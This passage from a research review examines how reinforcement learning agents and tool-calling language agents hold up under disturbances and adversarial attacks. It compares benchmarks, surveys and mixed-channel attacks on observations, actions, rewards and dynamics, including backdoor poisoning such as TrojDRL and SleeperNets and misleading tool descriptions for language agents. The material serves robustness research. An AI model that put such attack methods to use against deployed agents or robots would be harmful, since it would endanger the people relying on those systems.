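A disturbance can be random, adversarial, fixed or variable over time. A further mode, composition, stacks several disturbances. Reward disturbances apply only during training.

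Nearly all of the 273 configurations in the experiments disturb one thing at a time. The main comparison has 220 configurations, of which 212 change the physics of the task, such as gravity, limb size or friction, and eight alter the agent's actions in a maze. Another 44 test individual sources of disturbance on Hopper. The last nine belong to the compound tests, which use three sources on Hopper and four on Pusher, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. These nine are therefore probably seven tests of single sources and two of combinations.

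### A lead that shrinks as disturbances grow

In the main comparison, robust methods outscored standard ones at all four levels of disturbance, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest. For gravity on Hopper, those levels are changes of 10% and 40%. A score of 0 roughly matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert or another reference policy.

Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew, so the robust methods' relative lead may have changed less than their lead in points. For example, if the standard methods' average had fallen from 60 to 30, the relative lead would have been about 17% at both disturbance levels.

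Some of the robust methods' lead also comes from the algorithms they build on. Three offline methods that learn a generative model of the environment beat the average standard method by 9.8 points, but they beat IQL, the standard algorithm all three build on, by only 2.5 points.

None of the 220 configurations disturbs observations or combines channels. The shrinking lead therefore mainly shows that robust training helps less against large changes in physics.

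### The compound tests

For the compound tests, Chen and colleagues adapted settings from earlier work on moving robot policies from simulation to real hardware. Ranges marked × are multiples of the normal value.

| Task | Source | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Dynamics | Friction ×0.38–1.06, link mass ×0.81–1.17, motor gear ×0.84–1.14, and a 119-newton push on the torso every 625 steps |
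| Hopper | Action | Random torque noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 |
| Hopper | Latency | Commands arrive one or two steps late |
| Pusher | Dynamics | Link mass ×0.03–32, object mass ×0.11–3.8, joint damping ×0.02–1,800, motor gear ×0.18–5.7 |
| Pusher | Latency | The time between control steps varies |
| Pusher | Observation | Sensor noise equal to 12.5% of each reading's usual spread |
| Pusher | Semantics | The goal moves 0.25 metres diagonally |

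The Hopper task combines disturbed actions with changed physics, and the Pusher task combines disturbed observations with changed physics. Neither combines observation noise with action noise, the pair that the SAJA and ASA-PPO papers study.

Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, the two algorithms they considered strongest. ATLA-SA-PPO is the version of ATLA with a memory and a penalty on abrupt policy changes, and RORL learns from stored data. On both tasks, the combined disturbances did more damage than those from any single source, and both algorithms fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

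Disturbing the dynamics lowered the score most on both tasks. Latency came second on Hopper, lowering the score by about two-thirds, because a late command can make a balancing robot fall. On Pusher, the displaced goal came second and lowered the score by about a quarter.

Falling below half is less informative on Hopper than it sounds, because latency alone left only about a third of the score. Both algorithms in the compound tests were designed to withstand disturbed observations, which the Hopper test doesn't include. DR-SAC, which trains under randomly varied physics, was the best method against changed dynamics and late commands in the tests of individual sources, but it wasn't included in the compound tests. Their results therefore don't show how well the most suitable existing method would have performed.

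The damage from dynamics also depends on how many factors the source contains and how widely they vary. On each task, dynamics combines four factors, while every other source has one. The ranges on Pusher are very wide. Chen and colleagues draw joint damping so that each doubling within the range is equally likely, and only about one draw in eight falls between half and twice the normal value. An arm with several hundred times its normal damping may be unable to do the task under any policy.

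The disturbances ranked differently in a test on another kind of robot policy. Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and instructions, to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

### Whether the compound damage exceeds the sum

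On Hopper, the combined damage was almost certainly less than the sum of the separate losses. Latency lowered the score by about two-thirds and disturbed dynamics lowered it by more, so these two losses alone add up to more than 130% of the undisturbed score. Superadditive damage would require a score far below zero, which is unrealistic on Hopper because a random policy that soon falls over already scores zero.

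The StarCraft tests had the same saturation problem. Disturbances that each lower the score by a tenth would leave more room to detect an interaction.

The losses on Pusher don't show whether the combined effect is superadditive. Displacing the goal lowered the score by about a quarter, changing the dynamics lowered it by more, and latency and sensor noise each lowered it by less. If the dynamics change reduced the score by 40% and latency and sensor noise by 5% each, the separate losses would add up to 75%, and the combined effect would be superadditive only if less than 25% of the score remained. A combined score below half could mean a loss greater than 75% or one well short of it.

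### From observation training to action disturbances

In the tests of individual sources, ATLA-SA-PPO did best against both disturbed actions and disturbed observations, although it trains only against an observation adversary. Erdem and Üre found the opposite in their experiments with ASA-PPO, where agents trained on one channel usually did worse when the attack moved to the other.

Several features of the RobustRLlib test may have favoured ATLA-SA-PPO. ATLA-SA-PPO has a memory that can help it detect a persistent disturbance, and it trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO. The action disturbances were also fairly simple: random noise, a constant offset or a fixed rule that pushed against the agent's command. A learned adversary could have searched for weaknesses that these disturbances missed.

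### Several disturbances within the environment

The earlier suite *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 60 tasks and lets users disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment. Users can also combine disturbances, such as sensor noise and an outside force.

The published experiments rarely use this option. Gu and colleagues varied wind and gravity together on Ant, and torso and foot length together on Hopper. In both cases OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, did much worse than in an unchanging environment. However, all four factors belong to the transition channel. The experiments compare each pair only with an undisturbed run, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

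In two further tests, a robot had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together, or lift an object whose position and colour varied together. RSC, a method designed to remove misleading correlations from its training data, was more stable than ATLA and another robust method. The lifting task comes closest to disturbing two channels, because colour affects only what the agent observes. But both tests mainly measure whether an agent has learned a false association, such as expecting objects of one colour to be in one place.

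Gu and colleagues tested observation and action noise separately, and their results show that a combined test at the same strength would be hard to interpret. A PPO agent trained without noise on HalfCheetah scored 5,751. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the score to 901 when added to observations and to 3,790 when added to actions. The two losses total 6,811, which is more than the agent's original score. Observation noise also did about two and a half times as much damage as action noise of the same nominal size.

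Other studies also commonly test disturbances separately. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) trained Hopper agents to handle uncertain transitions, then tested them under action, observation and environment disturbances one at a time. Agents trained for little uncertainty failed under disturbance, while those trained for a lot became overly cautious.

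### Why random disturbances give at best a lower bound

Let $D(\delta)$ be the damage from a sequence of disturbances $\delta$, and suppose that a benchmark draws $\delta$ at random from a permitted set. An attacker who can choose any sequence in the set can do at least the average damage:

$$\mathbb E[D(\delta)] \le \max_\delta D(\delta)$$

A learned adversary can harm an agent much more than random noise does, as Zhang and colleagues showed on Hopper. The difference may be even larger when several channels are perturbed, because an attacker can coordinate the perturbations.

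The inequality holds only if the attacker controls the same factors within the same limits. Someone who has hacked a robot's sensors and motors can't make its arm 32 times heavier, so the Pusher result sets no lower bound on the damage that person could do. Gaussian noise also has no maximum size, so it doesn't correspond to an attacker whose perturbations are capped.

A random disturbance can appear harmless or even helpful. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, PPO agents trained with slightly noisy rewards scored 6,812 on HalfCheetah when tested without noise, compared with 5,751 for agents trained on clean rewards. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the single-agent experiments used only three training runs per method. Even if the benefit is real, an attacker who chose the false rewards could do serious harm.

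Both suites also include adversarial disturbances, but these are fairly basic. RobustRLlib's observation attack looks for the false reading that most changes the agent's next action, so, like PGD, it ignores longer-term effects. It also works only on policies without a memory, which rules out ATLA-SA-PPO. Gu and colleagues instead used a large language model to falsify observations on Ant, based on the current state and reward. This did more damage than uniform random noise, but the language model was not trained to find the most harmful readings. RobustRLlib's compound tests use none of these attacks. Their disturbances are random, except for the fixed displaced goal and the regular timing of the pushes.

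### Language agents that call tools

Researchers have begun to classify disturbances in the same way for language models that complete tasks by calling software tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 ordinary tasks and 3,522 perturbed versions, using 22 types of perturbation in four classes.

| Class | What changes | Typical loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
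|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos or rewording in the user's request or the tool descriptions | Under 5 |
| Action | An extra tool with the same name or a similar function | 10–20 |
| Reward | Misleading names, or misleading text about cost or speed | About 40 |
| Transition | The first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 |

The "reward" perturbation changes text that the agent reads when choosing a tool, not the training signal. For example, an agent might pick a tool with "Budget" in its name even though the description gives it a higher cost. By the definitions used for other attacks, this is an observation perturbation, so the results don't measure the effects of reward poisoning. The "action" perturbation also differs from an ordinary action attack, because it adds a confusing option to the agent's list without altering the call the agent makes.

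Zhou and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter model on perturbed tasks from the first three classes and tested it on all four. They compared it with a model that started from the same point but trained on clean tasks. Tool errors, which neither model had trained on, lowered accuracy by 31.5 points for the model trained on clean tasks and by 23.1 points for the model trained on perturbed tasks, a loss about 27% smaller.

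The starting model puts this improvement in perspective.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after a tool error (%) | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| Trained on clean tasks | 63.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| Trained on perturbed tasks | 64.3 | 41.2 | 23.1 |

Training on clean tasks made the model worse at recovering from errors. Much of the 27% reduction therefore comes from avoiding that side effect, although the model trained on perturbed tasks also scored about four points higher than the starting model after an error.

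Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence, and their failure counts support this. After a tool error, the model trained on clean tasks failed 808 times, and in 380 of those cases it gave up without making another call. The model trained on perturbed tasks failed 702 times and gave up in about 240 cases. It made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428, so the whole improvement came from giving up less often.

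Each perturbed test task contains only one of the 22 types, so the experiment measures transfer from some classes to another and does not test mixed attacks. The closest it comes to a combination is in the reward class, where pairing misleading text with an abbreviated name for the correct tool caused the largest losses. Combining classes could reveal a drawback of persistence. If the correct tool times out while a similar one is described as faster, an agent that keeps trying may be more likely to call the wrong tool.

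## What surveys and early multi-channel studies covered and left out

Surveys sort attacks by the component they target. They therefore list a mixed attack under one heading, or under two without showing that the attacker targeted both components together.

### How three surveys divide the field

*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks into four classes: state, action, reward and model. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same classes to more recent work. Attacks in the model class, which alter or steal the agent's network, fall outside the four channels. Schott and colleagues use only two classes, altered observations and altered dynamics. None of these surveys has a class for attacks that mix channels.

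Each scheme also merges two of the four channels.

| Channel | Ilahi and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Schott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | State | Observation |
| Action | Action | Dynamics |
| Transition | State | Dynamics |
| Reward | Reward | Left out |

An attacker who falsifies a robot's sensor readings and changes the floor under it would count as a "state" attacker in the two four-class surveys. One who alters motor commands and changes the floor would count as a "dynamics" attacker in Schott and colleagues' classification. Their summary table has no row for attacks that combine components.

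### What the surveys list and recommend

Ilahi and colleagues summarise 28 papers in a table with a column for each class. Only two papers have ticks in more than one column, and both proposed separate attacks on separate targets. TrojDRL has a tick only for state, although its stronger attacker altered observations, actions and rewards, so a reader could not tell from the table that it included a mixed attack.

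Wu and colleagues give more than one tick to six of 24 papers, but the ticks don't always mean the same thing. Two of the six describe ways to copy an agent's policy without perturbing anything. Another, AMCA, works out the most harmful joint action for a team, then falsifies observations so that the team takes it. It has ticks for state and action, although by this description it tampers only with observations.

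Two of the other entries are clearly mixed attacks. Rakhsha and colleagues attack rewards and transitions jointly, and MARNet, a backdoor attack on cooperating agents, combines a trigger in the environment with altered actions and rewards. Wu and colleagues discuss MARNet under manipulated observations.

The surveys give little guidance on combining channels. Ilahi and colleagues call for attacks that need few queries, because an attacker usually knows little about a real system. Wu and colleagues observe that most defences suit one type of attack, and call for a standard evaluation covering diverse attacks, tasks and resource limits. A test suite could meet those requirements by running many single-channel attacks one at a time.

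Schott and colleagues discuss which perturbations to train on. They expect observation attacks to improve perception, action attacks to improve tolerance of small execution errors, and transition attacks to help an agent cope with changed physics. If they are right, an agent that needs all three abilities has to train on all three channels. They also describe a training method that draws adversaries from a pool that can include both observation attackers and policies that disturb the environment. With such a pool, the agent encounters perturbations in both channels during training, though not necessarily in the same episode.

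Their survey first appeared in 2024, and a later version has a paragraph on mixed adversaries. Its only example is ASA-PPO, although GRAD had trained agents against mixed adversaries two years earlier. The paragraph describes ASA-PPO's adversary as dividing a shared budget between observations and actions, but the ASA-MDP caps each channel separately, so a reader could wrongly conclude that ASA-PPO had tested mixing at an equal total budget. The survey's list of next steps covers training stability, explainability, human feedback and language models, but not mixed attacks.

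### Early studies that tested channels one by one

Mandlekar and colleagues introduced Adversarially Robust Policy Learning (ARPL) in 2017. ARPL considers three kinds of disturbance: false observations, noise in the robot's motion, and changes to physical parameters such as mass. The last two belong to the transition channel. According to Wu and colleagues, ARPL uses the policy's gradients to construct physically meaningful perturbations during training and regulates them with a curriculum. Its test tasks included Hopper and HalfCheetah. ARPL thus covered both observations and transitions, but treated them as separate disturbances instead of combining them in a mixed attack.

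Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to survey attacks on observations, actions and dynamics. Their summary lists ten attacks on observations, one on actions and one on dynamics. They tested agents on two Atari games, two simulated robots and a driving simulator.

The attacks on different channels had little in common:

- **Observations.** Most of these attacks try to make the agent choose badly by changing what it sees. On the Atari games and the robots, the cap was 0.005 or 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.
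- **Actions.** A trained network shifts the agent's estimates of how good each action is, in order to lower its return. It needs white-box access, and its definition sets no cap on the shift.
- **Dynamics.** A learned search changes the environment's physical parameters, within a relative limit, until the agent ends up in a state the attacker has chosen. It only needs to query the agent.

Because the attacks differ in aim, access and units, their results can't show which channel is the most vulnerable. Nor can the results be used to predict the effect of combining attacks. For example, the dynamics search finds parameters that lead the agent to the target state when its observations are accurate. If the attacker also falsifies those observations, the agent will act differently, and the same parameters may lead it somewhere else.

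*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* more directly compared test-time attacks on observations and on actions across common algorithms, to address a lack of such comparisons. This can show that one algorithm is more sensitive to false observations and another to altered actions, but measuring how the two attacks interact also requires a condition in which the attacker perturbs both.

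The number of test conditions doubles with each added channel. A complete test of three channels has eight: no attack, three single channels, three pairs, and all three together. Testing each channel separately covers only the first four.

### Which combinations have evidence

The next table sorts the works on mixed attacks by the channels they combine. "Meta-MDP" stands for *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, whose attack theorem covers every combination at test time. "Random" means a benchmark applied compound shifts without a deliberate attacker. A dash means none of the works discussed so far fits the cell. The table is not based on a systematic search, so other papers may fill these gaps.

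| Channels | Test-time attack | Poisoning | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, action | Theorem: meta-MDP, SAJA. Experiment: SAJA, ASA-PPO, GRAD | — | Theorem: GRAD, Lee and colleagues. Experiment: ASA-PPO, GRAD, Lee and colleagues |
| Observation, reward | Theorem: meta-MDP | Theorem: SleeperNets. Experiment: SleeperNets, TrojDRL | Experiment: detectors tried on TrojDRL |
| Observation, transition | Theorem: meta-MDP. Random: RobustRLlib | — | Random: RobustRLlib |
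| Action, reward | Theorem: meta-MDP | Theorem: Rangi and colleagues, Liu and Lai | Theorem: meta-MDP |
| Action, transition | Theorem: meta-MDP. Random: RobustRLlib | — | Theorem: meta-MDP. Random: RobustRLlib |
| Reward, transition | Theorem: meta-MDP | Theorem and experiment: Rakhsha and colleagues | Theorem: meta-MDP, Lykouris and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Wei and colleagues |
| Observation, action, reward | Theorem: meta-MDP | Theorem: Q-Incept. Experiment: Q-Incept, TrojDRL, MARNet, RDT | Experiment: RDT, state sanitisation |
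| Observation, action, transition | Theorem: meta-MDP | — | — |
| Observation, reward, transition | Theorem: meta-MDP | — | — |
| Action, reward, transition | Theorem: meta-MDP | — | Theorem: meta-MDP |
| All four | Theorem: meta-MDP | Experiment: RIQL, TRACER | Theorem: RIQL. Experiment: RIQL, TRACER |

The detectors tested on TrojDRL are listed under observation and reward because both versions of that attack alter those two channels. The meta-MDP paper's hardness result for defences applies to every row that includes observations.

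Researchers have tested deliberate attacks on trained policies for only one combination in the table, observation with action. Many of the untested combinations include rewards, and these usually need no separate test because false rewards don't affect a fixed policy. The remaining gaps are observation with transition, action with transition, and all three channels together. The three-channel attack is the most important gap because it uses every channel through which an attacker can harm a fixed policy.

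The computation required is unlikely to explain why the three-channel test is missing. Schott and colleagues list simple gradient attacks on observations, actions and the environment's state, and estimate that each needs one forward and one backward pass through a network per time step. Running one of each would take about three times as much computation as running a single attack. Access to the environment is the harder requirement. The state attack they describe, EACN, needs controls that can move objects such as other cars, and a known relationship between each control and the agent's observations. Three attacks running independently might also work against one another.

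The "all four" row has more evidence than several of the pairs because the offline experiments corrupted every element of a stored record. Evidence is still missing for observation with transition, since the result for all four elements can't show how much of the damage that pair caused.

### Claims to be first

Several works claim to be the first to study a problem, and most of these claims hold only in a narrower form.

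TrojDRL's stronger attacker poisoned rewards and actions together in 2019, while also altering observations. In 2020, Rakhsha and colleagues combined reward attacks with transition attacks, which include action attacks. Neither work showed that poisoning both rewards and actions can achieve a target that is unreachable by poisoning only one of them. Among the works in the table, Rangi and colleagues were the first to prove this, in 2022.

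Joint attacks on observations and actions existed before Guo and colleagues published SAJA in 2025, although they say there were none. Sun and colleagues had proposed a hybrid attack in 2021, and by 2023 GRAD was training mixed adversaries against already trained agents. Guo and colleagues' claim may still be correct for test-time attacks that perturb both the observations and the actions of a cooperating team. The two earlier attacks targeted single agents, and MARNet, which targets teams, tampers with actions and rewards during training. AMCA is not a counterexample if it changes only observations.

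Erdem and Üre report that adversarial training on one channel also protects against attacks on the other, but that the amount of protection depends on which channel was used in training. They present this finding as new, and none of the earlier works discussed here contradicts that. *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* compared the same two channels, but it studied the natural robustness of standard algorithms and did not test whether adversarial training on one channel protects the other. GRAD trained and tested its agents on the same kind of attack. The claim to novelty is therefore plausible, but the size of the asymmetry depends on the caps on attack strength. A stronger observation attack or a weaker action attack would make the protection look more unequal even if the agents were the same.

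Ilahi and colleagues believed their survey was the first attempt to classify attacks by the component each attack targets, but Xiao and colleagues had published such a classification in 2019. In a later survey, Wu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning, although Ilahi and colleagues and Schott and colleagues had each published one by then.

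### Attacks on deployed systems

These works document mixed attacks only in simulators, games and stored data sets, not on deployed or physical reinforcement learning systems. Ruling out a real attack would also require searching incident databases and manufacturers' security notices, where one would be more likely to appear than in a research paper.

An attack might also leave few traces. Ilahi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Clark and colleagues tampered with a navigating robot's sensor data and sent it the wrong way. When the tampering stopped, the robot returned to the correct route by itself. That attack used only one channel, but a brief attack on several channels would also leave an investigator little to find, unless the system had logged both its raw sensor data and the commands its motors carried out.

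Xiao and colleagues suggest how an attacker might reach each channel. Malware in the image-processing software could change observations, a compromised actuator could change actions, and a different road surface or weight distribution could change the dynamics. They add that attackers could intercept wireless messages between a robot and its computer. If the same link carries both camera images and motor commands, a single breach would expose both channels. They classify only the dynamics attack as physically feasible, meaning that someone could apply it directly to the environment.
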